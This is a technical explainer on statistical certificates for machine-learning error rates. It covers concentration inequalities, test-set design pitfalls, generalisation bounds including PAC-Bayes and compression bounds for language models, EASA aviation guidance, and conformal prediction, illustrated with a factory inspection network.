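When nearly every run passes, σ² is tiny and the first term almost vanishes. The table compares the three methods' upper limits on the failure rate for the tests described so far.

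| Test | δ | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection network: 3 errors in 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0016 | 0.00078 |
| Hertneck and colleagues: about 45 failures in 34,980 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0023 | 0.0018 |
| Benazet and colleagues: about 700 failures in 35,000 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.022 |

Yu and colleagues mark each run as a pass or a failure, so the exact bound would have worked even better. The Bernstein inequality is most useful for graded scores that vary little.

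Graded scores also need a careful definition. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) gives each run one mark for stability and another for staying within limits, averages the two, and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average. It then treats the result as a bound on the probability that both conditions hold. But a controller that is always stable and breaks a limit in 10 percent of runs has an average of 0.95, even though only 90 percent of its runs meet both conditions.

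*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) bases its safety guarantee on a filter rather than on statistics. The network proposes a sequence of inputs, and the filter checks it in simulation. If the sequence would break a limit, or perform too much worse than a stored backup plan, the machine follows the backup. The safety proof holds for any network if the model of the machine is accurate and the first backup plan is valid. Without the filter, the networks broke a limit in 0.6 to 7 percent of runs.

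They use Hoeffding's inequality only for performance. From 3,000 runs with δ = 0.05, they certify that the filter accepts at least 94.3 percent of the proposals for a robot arm on average. The inequality suits these runs because each one's score is a fraction between 0 and 1. Bounding the average is appropriate here because a rejected proposal reduces efficiency only slightly.

An engineer doesn't need statistics at all if they can limit how fast the outputs of the controller and the network change as their inputs change. Small errors at closely spaced training points then imply small errors everywhere between them. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) calculates how dense the training points must be, and *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) extends the approach to controllers whose outputs change quickly in places. These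 certificates have no δ, but the number of points can grow enormously with the number of inputs. Hertneck and colleagues used a grid of 1.6 million points for two inputs. A grid equally fine in each of the robot arm's 11 inputs would need about 10^34 points.

### Small tests and the normal approximation

Many published error bars come from a simpler formula, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the *standard error*, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent measurements approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for language models, argues against using this formula on small tests. Such tests are increasingly common because questions that experts must write are expensive, and some benchmarks have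 only a few dozen questions.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each value, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95 percent intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, some of the approximation's intervals extended beyond 100 percent and others had zero width.

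The approximation is worst at very low error rates, which are usually the ones that matter for certificates. If the network makes no errors on the test, the standard error is zero and the formula gives an upper limit of zero. The approximation is reliable only when there are a reasonable number of errors as well as a large number of tests. For three errors in 10,000 parts, the formula gives a limit of 0.00058, but a network with that true error rate would make three or fewer errors about 17 percent of the time, not the intended 5 percent.

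For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*. The Wilson interval also uses the normal distribution, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true rate instead of from the observed rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for ten trials per task, where ten successes give a range from 72 to 100 percent.

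Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide in practice. That is a fair criticism when the aim is to compare models, but a certificate must keep the chance of a false limit at or below δ, and the Wilson interval doesn't always do so. After 2,995 tests without an error, its one-sided 95 percent limit is about 0.0009. A network with that true error rate would get through all 2,995 tests without an error 6.7 percent of the time, which is more than the 5 percent allowed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies controllers trained by trial and error, uses the exact interval because its confidence is at least 1 − δ for every sample size and every true failure rate.

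### Test cases that share a cause

These formulas assume that the test cases are independent, but they can't be used to check whether they are. Hertneck and colleagues counted each run as a single case. Successive steps in a run are nearly identical, so counting them separately would have greatly overstated the number of independent cases.

Language-model tests have the same problem when several questions refer to one passage, since a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of such tests, even a standard correction for grouped questions gave intervals that were too narrow when the test was small. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian one that explicitly modelled the groups had the right coverage at every test size.

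Suppose the engineer tests one day's production, 10,000 parts in 25 batches of 400. A standard approximation treats n parts as equivalent to n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where m is the number of parts per batch and r is the correlation between errors on two parts from the same batch. With r = 0.01, the 10,000 parts are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. If the network is always right on every part in a batch or wrong on every part, they are equivalent to only 25, and even a test with no errors gives an upper limit of 11 percent on the error rate.

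Dependence usually shows up as errors clustered together, so three errors in the same batch are more worrying than three in different batches. If a test finds no errors, the engineer can't use its results to check for dependence and has to prevent it by picking the parts at random. Even then, the month she samples contains only about 750 batches, which limits her evidence about future batches however many parts she tests from each.

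### Wrong labels and automated graders

The limit applies to disagreement with the labels, so wrong labels distort it. If the inspector mislabels one part in 500 at random, a perfect network will appear to make about 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The exact limit is then 0.0029, so the network fails a test for ε = 0.001. This wastes a good network but doesn't endanger anyone. Mistakes that the network and the inspector share are more dangerous because they aren't counted, and they are likely when the network learned from that inspector's labels.

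A common remedy for wrong labels is to recheck only the parts on which the network and the label disagree, which makes the result look better than it is. The engineer asks a second inspector to re-examine the 20 disagreements, and he finds that the network was right about 17. She reports three errors and a limit of 0.00078. But nobody has re-examined the 9,980 parts on which the network and the label agreed, so the correction can only lower the count. To find shared mistakes, the second inspector also has to judge a random sample of the agreements. Even if he finds no errors in a sample of 2,995, up to one in 1,000 agreements could still be wrong, at 95 percent confidence. The two limits add up to about 0.0018, and the union bound guarantees only 90 percent confidence in that sum.

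Automated graders make large tests affordable, and developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. If the grader detects a real error with probability s, the rate of errors it reports is at least s times the true error rate, so the true rate is at most the reported rate divided by s. Suppose the factory uses a scanner as its grader, and the scanner catches 45 out of 50 known errors. The exact bound puts s at 0.80 or more with 95 percent confidence. If the scanner then reports three errors in 10,000 parts, the exact bound puts its long-run rate of reported errors at 0.00078 or less, also with 95 percent confidence. The true error rate is therefore at most 0.00078/0.80, or about 0.00098, with 90 percent confidence overall.

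This works only if the 50 known errors are typical of the errors the network makes. An engineer who creates them by reversing correct verdicts on obvious cracks will overestimate s, because the network's real errors are probably on parts that are hard for the scanner too.

### Repeated looks and reused test sets

Suppose the engineer plans a zero-error test on 2,995 parts and finds one error. She extends the test to 4,742 parts, which would have been enough if she had planned to allow one error. If she finds a second error, she extends it again. Each test is valid by itself, but a bad network has several chances to pass. For a network with a true error of 0.001, the chance of passing rises from 5 percent to 7.6 percent with one extension and to about 11 percent with three. A simple correction is to set the maximum number of tests in advance and divide δ among them.

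Hertneck and colleagues enlarged their test whenever it failed, up to a set maximum, and mention no correction for this. The omission hardly matters for their result, because 45 failures in 34,980 runs is overwhelming evidence of a failure rate below 1 percent. Yu and colleagues also enlarge a failed test, but when the network passes, they test it again on a new, independent sample and accept it only if it passes that too. If it fails the second test, they start again. Each restart is another chance to pass by luck, so δ should cover all the restarts together. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses *sequential* tests for robots, which account for checking the results as they come in and can save trials when the answer becomes clear early.

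Testing many networks on the same parts requires the union-bound correction described earlier. For 1,000 fixed versions, the correction raises the required number of error-free tests from 2,995 to about 9,900. If the best version makes three errors in 10,000 tests, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.0017 instead of 0.00078.

The versions have to be fixed before the test, or at least not depend on its details. Suppose the engineer trains one version after another until one passes, and learns only whether each passed. Each new version then depends only on all the earlier ones having failed, so she could have written out the whole list in advance, and 9,900 tests are still enough for 1,000 versions.

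If she also learns how many errors each version made, her next step can depend on that number. Suppose the report gives the exact number up to ten and "more than ten" beyond that. A failed version can then lead to any of 11 successors, and ten rounds could produce about 2.6 billion different networks. The union bound has to cover all of them, which requires about 24,700 tests, more than twice as many as for 1,000 fixed versions. If she looks at the misjudged photographs, the number of possible successors is too large for this method to be useful. She can still learn from those photographs, but she then needs a second sample that she doesn't use until she has frozen the final version.

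## Deriving a bound from the training data

The network can't learn from labelled parts that the engineer sets aside for a test. A *generalisation bound* instead puts an upper limit on the true error using only the training data. It starts from the *training error*, the fraction of training examples that the network gets wrong, and adds a penalty that depends on how many different networks training could have produced. Researchers have reduced this penalty a great deal over the past 25 years, but a direct test still usually gives a much lower limit.

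### Why training error proves nothing by itself

Suppose the engineer trains a network on 300,000 labelled photographs, a month's production, and it classifies all of them correctly. The zero-error calculation doesn't apply, because the network may have memorised them.

Real networks can memorise on this scale. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, gave random labels to the images in standard data sets, and ordinary networks still learned to reproduce them. The training error was close to zero, but the true error was no better than guessing, because nobody can predict a random label on a new image.

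### Counting the possible networks

The correction for twenty candidate networks also works for all the networks that training might have produced. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, give the general form. For a finite collection H and n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in H satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

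The union bound multiplies the e^(−2nt²) in Hoeffding's inequality by |H|, and setting the product equal to δ and solving for t gives the penalty. Because the limit holds for every network in H at once, it holds for whichever one training produces.

Any network stored on a computer belongs to a finite collection. A million weights of 32 bits each allow 2^32,000,000 networks, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 300,000 photographs, the penalty is 6.1 and the bound on the error rate is 610 percent. Such a bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it is no better than what guessing or the definition of an error rate already ensures. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 would take about 111 billion photographs. The engineer could instead keep her 300,000 photographs and shrink H to about 2^82 networks, but then everything learned in training would have to fit into 82 bits, or about ten typed characters.

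### VC dimension

Counting weights treats two networks as different even if they give the same verdict on every photograph. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the ways a class of models can label a sample, which works for infinite classes too. The *VC dimension* d of a class is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that reject any part longer than some threshold has a VC dimension of 1. These rules can give either verdict on a single part, but none of them can reject the shorter of two parts and accept the longer. When the sample size n is larger than d, the number of possible labellings grows much more slowly than 2^n, which keeps the penalty finite.

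EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, prints this version in its guidance on machine learning:

gap < √((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n),

where the gap is the difference between the training error and the true error. For d = 10^6 and a gap of 0.01, n has to be about 1.2 × 10^11, or 34,000 years of the factory's production. (Vapnik's textbook version has slightly larger terms and needs about 9 percent more.) By Hoeffding's inequality, a test on fresh parts achieves the same margin with about 15,000 parts at 95 percent confidence, which the factory makes in a day and a half.

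Lowering δ from 0.05 to 10^−9 barely changes the bound, because it adds only about 18 to a numerator of 12 million. Almost all of that numerator comes from the VC dimension d, and a value of one million is modest. Sicilia, Zhao and colleagues (2021) estimate in *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* that a small gap requires orders of magnitude more examples than the network has weights. ResNet-18, the standard image network they used, has more than ten million weights.

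### PAC-Bayes: paying for surprise

The union bound above gives every network an equal share of δ. The engineer can do better by giving larger shares to the networks she expects training to find. *PAC-Bayes* bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, develop this idea using two probability distributions over networks:

- The *prior*, P, is one that she fixes before seeing the data used to calculate the bound.
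- The *posterior*, Q, is one that she chooses after training, in any way she likes.

Despite the names, P doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs and Q doesn't have to follow from Bayes' rule. If P is a bad choice, the bound is loose but still holds.

The penalty depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. It is zero if Q and P are the same, and large if Q favours networks that P made very unlikely. In the form that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

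average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where both averages are over networks drawn from Q. If P is uniform over a finite collection and Q picks a single network, the divergence is ln|H|, and we are nearly back to the union bound.

Suppose instead that P and Q are bell curves centered on two settings of the weights, with the same spread σ for every weight. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two settings, divided by 2σ². With a million weights and σ = 0.01, moving each weight by 0.001 gives a divergence of 5,000 and a penalty of 0.09 on 300,000 photographs. Moving each by 0.0001 reduces the divergence to 50 and the penalty to 0.01. The penalty grows with the distance training moves the weights from the prior's center, so even a very large network can have a small penalty if its weights move little.

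The drawback is that the bound covers a *stochastic* network, which draws slightly different weights from Q for each photograph and so might classify the same part as sound once and defective the next time. Such a network performs well only if most weight settings near the trained ones do too, a condition known as a *flat minimum*. Sicilia and colleagues regard this as part of the bound's appeal, because it gives a reason why the network generalises.

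### The early numbers

In 2001, Langford and Caruana applied PAC-Bayes to neural networks in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*. They trained networks with two hidden units on 100 and 200 examples, then found how much noise each weight could take before accuracy fell by a set amount. Weights that had little effect on accuracy got a lot of noise, which reduced their contribution to the divergence. The resulting bounds were not vacuous, and were two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best bounds for ordinary networks.

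Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used the training data to bound the error rates of stochastic networks with hundreds of thousands of weights or more. The networks sorted handwritten digits into two groups. The bounds were between about 16 and 22 percent, while the networks got 3 to 4 percent of new digits wrong.

Later work often trains the prior on part of the data. The bound is still valid if it is computed only on the rest, and the posterior can still learn from all the data. Sicilia and colleagues tested this on skin images, with about 2,300 examples for outlining lesions and 9,000 for classifying them. They compared it with a Hoeffding bound computed on a tenth of the data, which the competing networks did not train on. The Hoeffding bound was slightly better, though the stochastic networks had the advantage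 of learning from all the examples.

### Compression

A prior can also favour networks with short descriptions. Suppose the engineer fixes a file format in advance, and training produces a network that takes C bits in that format. If the prior gives each network a probability that roughly halves with every extra bit, the bound for an ordinary, non-random network is

true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

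The term 2 ln C is needed because the file's length isn't known beforehand. With 300,000 photographs, a 100-bit network has a penalty of 0.012. Nobody can write a useful image network in 100 bits from scratch, but the engineer can start from a network that someone else trained on other data and count only the bits that describe the changes.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) used compression to obtain the first such bounds for language models. Its method, SubLoRA, restricts training to a small number of adjustable directions and then rounds the results coarsely. The loss has no maximum, because a model can give the correct next word a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so they mixed each prediction with a uniform guess to cap the loss. According to Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, compressing the weights so severely makes the model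 substantially worse.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extends the approach to models that learn by trial and error on tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and coding. A language model's answer depends on random numbers as well as on its weights. Zhu and colleagues treat these numbers as part of the input, so the answer becomes a fixed function of the input and the weights, and the usual argument applies.

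The experiment started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. The first step was to train a "teacher" version with no severe limit on its size. A much more constrained "student" was then trained to imitate the teacher, and the student's adjustable numbers were rounded to five levels. The bound's penalty for complexity depends only on the student's final changes, however much searching the teacher did to find a good solution.

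The students kept 84 to 97 percent of the teachers' accuracy. The accuracy guaranteed with 95 percent confidence was 9 to 51 points higher than the starting model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points lower than the student's. The data sets were large, with about 439,000 to 2.5 million questions. In the three smaller ones, the limited number of questions accounted for 7 to 8 points of the penalty, which by the formula corresponds to roughly a kilobyte of changes.

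These results are impressive for bounds that come from training data, but a test on held-out data would do better. Holding back 15,000 of the 456,285 mathematics questions, about 3 percent, would give a margin of one percentage point by Hoeffding's inequality. The guarantee would also apply to the more accurate teacher. In Zhu and colleagues' own theory, the compression penalty disappears when a model is evaluated on data that played no part in choosing it, and only a Hoeffding term remains.

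### Describing a network by its examples

A network can also have a short description in terms of its training data. If the engineer can rebuild it exactly from 1,000 of the 300,000 photographs, the other 299,000 can serve as test data. But if she chose the 1,000 after looking at the results, the bound must include a penalty for the number of possible choices. With the sample-compression bound in Bazinet and colleagues' paper, this penalty is about 0.11. If she picked the 1,000 at random before training, the other photographs are an ordinary test sample and the Hoeffding margin is 0.002.

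Bazinet and colleagues use this and other methods to certify a network without altering it. They train a second network, the *surrogate*, for which a good bound is available. Whenever the original network makes an error, either the surrogate makes an error too or the two disagree. Therefore

true error of the original ≤ true error of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

The engineer can count disagreements on fresh photographs without labelling them, and the exact binomial bound turns the count into a limit.

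They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a ResNet-18 that misclassified 5.84 percent of the test images. At 99 percent confidence, the limits were:

| Method used to certify the surrogate | Upper limit on the original's error |
|---|---|
| Training on a random subset | 17.4% |
| PAC-Bayes | 28.1% |
| Compressing the weights | 35.1% |
| Choosing a subset with Pick-To-Learn | 57.1% |

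Guessing would give an error rate of 90 percent. An older type of bound, based on the sizes of the network's weights, gave a limit of about 4 × 10^21 percent.

The best result came from the random subset, where the surrogate's guarantee is a test-set bound. The PAC-Bayes result is also close to a test-set bound. Bazinet and colleagues trained the prior on 60 or 70 percent of the data, and the posterior barely moved from it, with an average divergence of 1.6, so the remaining data was mostly used to check a network that already existed. Similarly, the surrogate with compressed weights was first trained on half the data and improved only slightly, if at all, when trained on the rest.

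### Not vacuous, but not useful

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's bound for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, is non-vacuous but weak. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The penalty in their bound depends on how many of these features the model uses, rather than on its number of weights.

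The loss is in bits per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits. The bound is 14.84 bits, so it is not vacuous, but the measured loss is 7.37 bits. Raising 2 to the power of each loss converts it into a number of equally likely choices. The bound guarantees that the model does at least as well as a uniform guess among about 29,000 tokens, while the measured loss is equivalent to a uniform guess among about 165.

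Some of this looseness is avoidable. Of the 24,576 features on the list, 24,399 are in use, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal approximate the number of ways to choose them with a formula that is poor when nearly everything is chosen. Choosing which 24,399 features to keep is the same as choosing which 177 to leave out, and counting those choices directly would reduce the penalty from about 7 bits to 1.4 and the bound to about 9.3 bits.

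Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal calculate the bound on 70,000 sequences of text with the model already frozen. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly, which is simpler, would give a tighter limit, with a margin of about 0.08 bits. They defend their bound as an explanation of why the model generalises, since Hoeffding's inequality treats the model as a black box.

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for a *prompt*, the written instruction to a language model, that would make the model detect hate speech. They also used a language model to set the prior, which gave natural and relevant prompts a higher probability. Their best bound used only 160 examples and limited the error rate to 46.8 percent with 90 percent confidence. The measured test error was 11.2 percent.

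The next table compares these bounds with direct tests. For the images, the test would use the 9,000 photographs on which Bazinet and colleagues counted disagreements, along with the photographs' labels. For GPT-2 it would use the same 70,000 sequences, and for the prompt, half of the 160 examples. The calculations assume that the measured error rates would stay the same.

| Model | Measured | Published bound | Guessing | Limit from a direct test |
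|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinet and colleagues' image network | 5.84% | 17.4% | 90% | about 6.4% |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's GPT-2 | 7.37 bits | 14.84 bits | 15.62 bits | about 7.45 bits |
| Madras and colleagues' prompt | 11.2% | 46.8% | 50% | about 17% |

A bound is "not vacuous" if it beats guessing, but to be useful for a certificate, it has to fall below the ε that the application requires. If one part in a hundred is defective, a network that labels every part as sound has an error rate of 1 percent, so a bound of 17 percent isn't enough to show that the inspection network is better than no inspection.

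### Can better mathematics close the gap?

Two theoretical results suggest that part of the difficulty is fundamental. In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) challenged the strategy of bounding the gap between training and test error for every network in a class at once. In one experiment, they trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, and it did well on new points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and relabeled it correctly. The moved points looked just like a fresh sample, but the network misclassified almost all of them.

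Any bound that covers all typical networks and all typical samples has to cover this pair of network and sample. The error on the sample is near 100 percent and the true error is near zero, so the bound must allow a gap of nearly 100 percent. Restricting the class to networks that do well on new data doesn't help, because this network is one of them. Nagarajan and Kolter also found that some published bounds got worse as the training set grew.

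A guarantee only has to stop the true error from being much higher than the error on the sample, but the standard proofs give the same penalty in both directions. The objection therefore counts against them even if the pair is misleading in the harmless direction. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) replies differently. It studies a similar example and bounds the network's error through a related predictor that does belong to a class with small gaps. Bazinet and colleagues use their surrogates in a similar way.

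Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to be Found*, considered bounds calculated only from the training set and the finished network. Two factories could have the same training photographs and labels, and hence the same network. The network could be right about every part outside the training set in the first factory but mislabel half of them in the second, where the labels of those parts are random. The bound is the same for both factories, so if it is high enough to hold for the second, it is far too high for the first.

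Gastpar and colleagues proved that when a class of networks is large enough to fit almost any labels, no bound of this kind can be close to the true error for every learning method and every distribution. Letting the bound also depend on the learning method doesn't fully solve the problem, because if the method learns well on certain distributions, no bound for it can be tight on all of them.

But the engineer needs a tight bound only for her own factory, and the theorem allows a prior suited to photographs of metal parts to give her one. The theorem also doesn't limit test-set bounds, because she can label some fresh parts, which would quickly show which of the two factories she is in.

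### When a training-data bound is worth having

The case for these bounds is strongest when labelled data is scarce. With 2,300 medical images, holding back a tenth leaves about 230 for testing, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 8 percentage points. If the disease is rare, those 230 images may include several of the few positive cases available for training. PAC-Bayes allows the network to train on all the images, although for Sicilia and colleagues the resulting guarantee was no better.

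Bounds can also help an engineer choose among models, because a bound that holds for every model at once stays valid after the engineer picks the model with the lowest one. Madras and colleagues first searched for the most accurate prompt on the training examples and got a long definition of hate speech, with a test error of 14.1 percent. Searching for the lowest bound instead gave "Is this hate speech?", with a test error of 11.2 percent. This is only one data set, and other evidence is mixed. Langford and Caruana's bound was lowest after about 12,000 training steps on both of their problems, while the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on one and 18,000 on the other. Bazinet and colleagues note that bounds based on the sizes of weights sometimes rank networks in the wrong order.

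A disagreement bound also lets the engineer certify a modified version of a network she has already certified, without labelling more parts. Suppose her network has a certificate for ε = 0.001 at 95 percent confidence, and she rounds its weights so that it will run on a cheaper camera. She runs both versions on 10,000 fresh, unlabelled photographs, and they always agree. The rounded version then disagrees with the original on at most 0.0003 of parts, again with 95 percent confidence. The limits and their failure probabilities both add, so the rounded version's true error is at most 0.0013 with 90 percent confidence.

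### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

EASA has made generalisation bounds an explicit objective for companies that want approval for machine learning in aviation. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Two of them concern the subject of this section:

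- LM-04: the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds".
- LM-14: the applicant should verify those bounds using the test data set, and record the evidence.

For LM-04, EASA suggests using statistical learning theory, gives the VC formula and mentions that compressing a model can give stronger bounds. But it says that for neural networks and other large models, the bounds are often too high to be useful unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. EASA made this assessment earlier, in a 2020 report written with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing automated flight systems. It says applicants may be able to use sharper bounds in future. For now, it allows a bound from the testing phase that doesn't depend on the model's complexity, but notes that the applicant then needs a large test set as well as the training data.

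For most neural networks, the practical way to meet LM-04 is to calculate the bound from the test set. But checking that bound against the same test set is circular, so LM-14 adds little unless the applicant has a second sample. A VC bound can be checked against the test set, but it is too loose for the check to reveal much. With a VC dimension of a million and 300 days of the factory's photographs, it allows a gap of 0.77, and almost any test result would be consistent with that.

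The test set also has to stay independent. EASA warns that if an applicant changes the data or the training because of poor test results, the test set may no longer be valid and the applicant may need a new one. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a second report with Daedalean, adds that testing several models on the same data can invalidate the guarantee unless it is carefully controlled.

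Issue 02 left the details of both objectives to a research project called MLEAP. EASA (2024) published the project's final report and said the findings would support its rulemaking. The guarantee of generalisation is one of the report's three main themes. EASA begins to turn the guidance into regulation in its notice of proposed amendment NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the requirements of the EU AI Act.

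EASA (2026) has since released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August 2026. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent, and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning. The formulas in this section don't automatically carry over to reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues point out that the situations a reinforcement learning system learns from depend on its own earlier behaviour, so they are not independent draws from one distribution. Their bound holds because the questions are drawn independently, even though the model's answers change during training. An aircraft controller that learns in a simulator would need something similar, such as starting states drawn independently from a fixed distribution, with each whole flight counted as one example.

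## Letting the network widen its answer or abstain

An engineer whose network makes too many errors can let it give less definite answers, either a list of possible labels or no verdict on hard cases. By adjusting the length of the lists or the number of undecided cases, she can often meet a strict error limit even with a mediocre network, but someone then has to deal with the lists and the undecided cases.

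### A list that usually contains the right answer

Suppose the factory sends its defective parts to a repair bench, where a second network classifies each part's fault as one of ten kinds. Its best guess is right only 80 percent of the time. The repairers would accept a short list of faults if it contained the true fault for 90 percent of parts. The probability that the list contains the true fault is its *coverage*.

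*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, can produce such lists from any network. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe its most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*:

1. Freeze the network and choose a *score* that is high when a label fits the photograph badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the label.
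2. Hold back n labelled parts that played no part in training, called the *calibration set*, and calculate each part's score for its true label.
3. Choose the allowed miss rate α. Sort the scores and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For each new part, list every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 1,000 calibration parts and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the list contains every fault the network gives a probability of at least 0.15. For a photograph with a probability of 0.9 for a crack, the list contains only the crack. For one with 0.40 for a crack, 0.35 for porosity and 0.20 for a burr, it contains all three.

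The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. It ranks the new part's score for its true label together with the 1,000 calibration scores, from smallest to largest. If the parts are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. If its rank is 901 or less, at most 900 calibration scores lie below it, so it can't exceed the 901st smallest calibration score, and the list contains the true label. The probability of this is 901/1,001, just over 90 percent. Ties between scores can only increase it.

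Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d., but it generally fails if the factory changes a tool between making the calibration parts and making the new part.

The coverage guarantee holds even if the network is useless, because the proof doesn't use the network's accuracy. With random scores, the lists would contain nine of the ten faults on average and would still include the right one 90 percent of the time. The quality of the network and the score determines only how long the lists are. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) compares four conformal methods on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a target coverage of 95 percent. The basic method and one that rescales the scores by their estimated variability both achieved 94.7 percent, but the basic method's lists had 5.1 labels on average and the other's had 7.4. A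 good network gets about 94 percent of these photographs right with a single label, so lists of five or more suggest that the network was weak.

The size of the calibration set also limits the coverage the engineer can promise. With 1,000 parts, the highest threshold she can set is the largest calibration score, which gives coverage of 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 percent. To promise 99.9999 percent, she would need 999,999 calibration parts or would have to list all ten faults every time.

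### What one calibration set gives

The 90 percent is an average over calibration sets as well as over new parts. The engineer calibrates once and uses the same threshold for months, so she needs to know the coverage her own set gives. If the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a *Beta distribution*, a type of distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

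For 1,000 calibration parts and α = 0.1, the parameters are 901 and 100, and the standard deviation is about 0.0095. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore expect coverage to typically fall between 88 and 92 percent, and consider 1,000 parts enough for most purposes. With 50 parts, the standard deviation is 0.041, so a calibration set that gives 85 percent coverage is not unusual.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) argues that this matters most in medicine, where labelled cases are scarce. Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, as its advocates often point out, but Kladny and colleagues argue that it effectively assumes frequent recalibration on fresh cases, which they consider infeasible in a clinic. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images of colon tissue in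 nine classes, then calibrated it for 90 percent coverage on many small sets. With ten images per set, average coverage was above 90 percent, but 19 percent of the sets gave coverage below 85 percent. They report that this shortfall disappeared only when the sets reached 200 images.

The theory predicts almost exactly this result. With ten calibration cases, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, so coverage is below 85 percent only if all ten scores fall in the lowest 85 percent of the distribution. The probability of that is 0.85^10, or 19.7 percent. If a company calibrated each of its 200 factories on ten parts, average coverage across the company would be about 91 percent, but about 39 factories would have less than 85 percent.

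An engineer can protect herself by asking for a guarantee with two parameters, like those in the earlier sections. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to choose a threshold that gives coverage of at least 1 − ε for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. If the engineer uses the k-th smallest of n scores, coverage falls below 90 percent only if at most n − k scores land in the highest 10 percent of the distribution, and the binomial formula gives the probability that this happens. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, she has to use the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st. A simpler version based on Hoeffding's inequality would require the 940th, which makes the lists longer than necessary.

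| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Score to use for 90% coverage with 95% confidence | Average coverage with that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 | 20% | none is high enough | – |
| 50 | 0.041 | 11% | 49th smallest | 96.1% |
| 200 | 0.021 | 1.5% | 188th smallest | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | below 0.001% | 916th smallest | 91.5% |

(The second and third columns are for the ordinary threshold with α = 0.1.)

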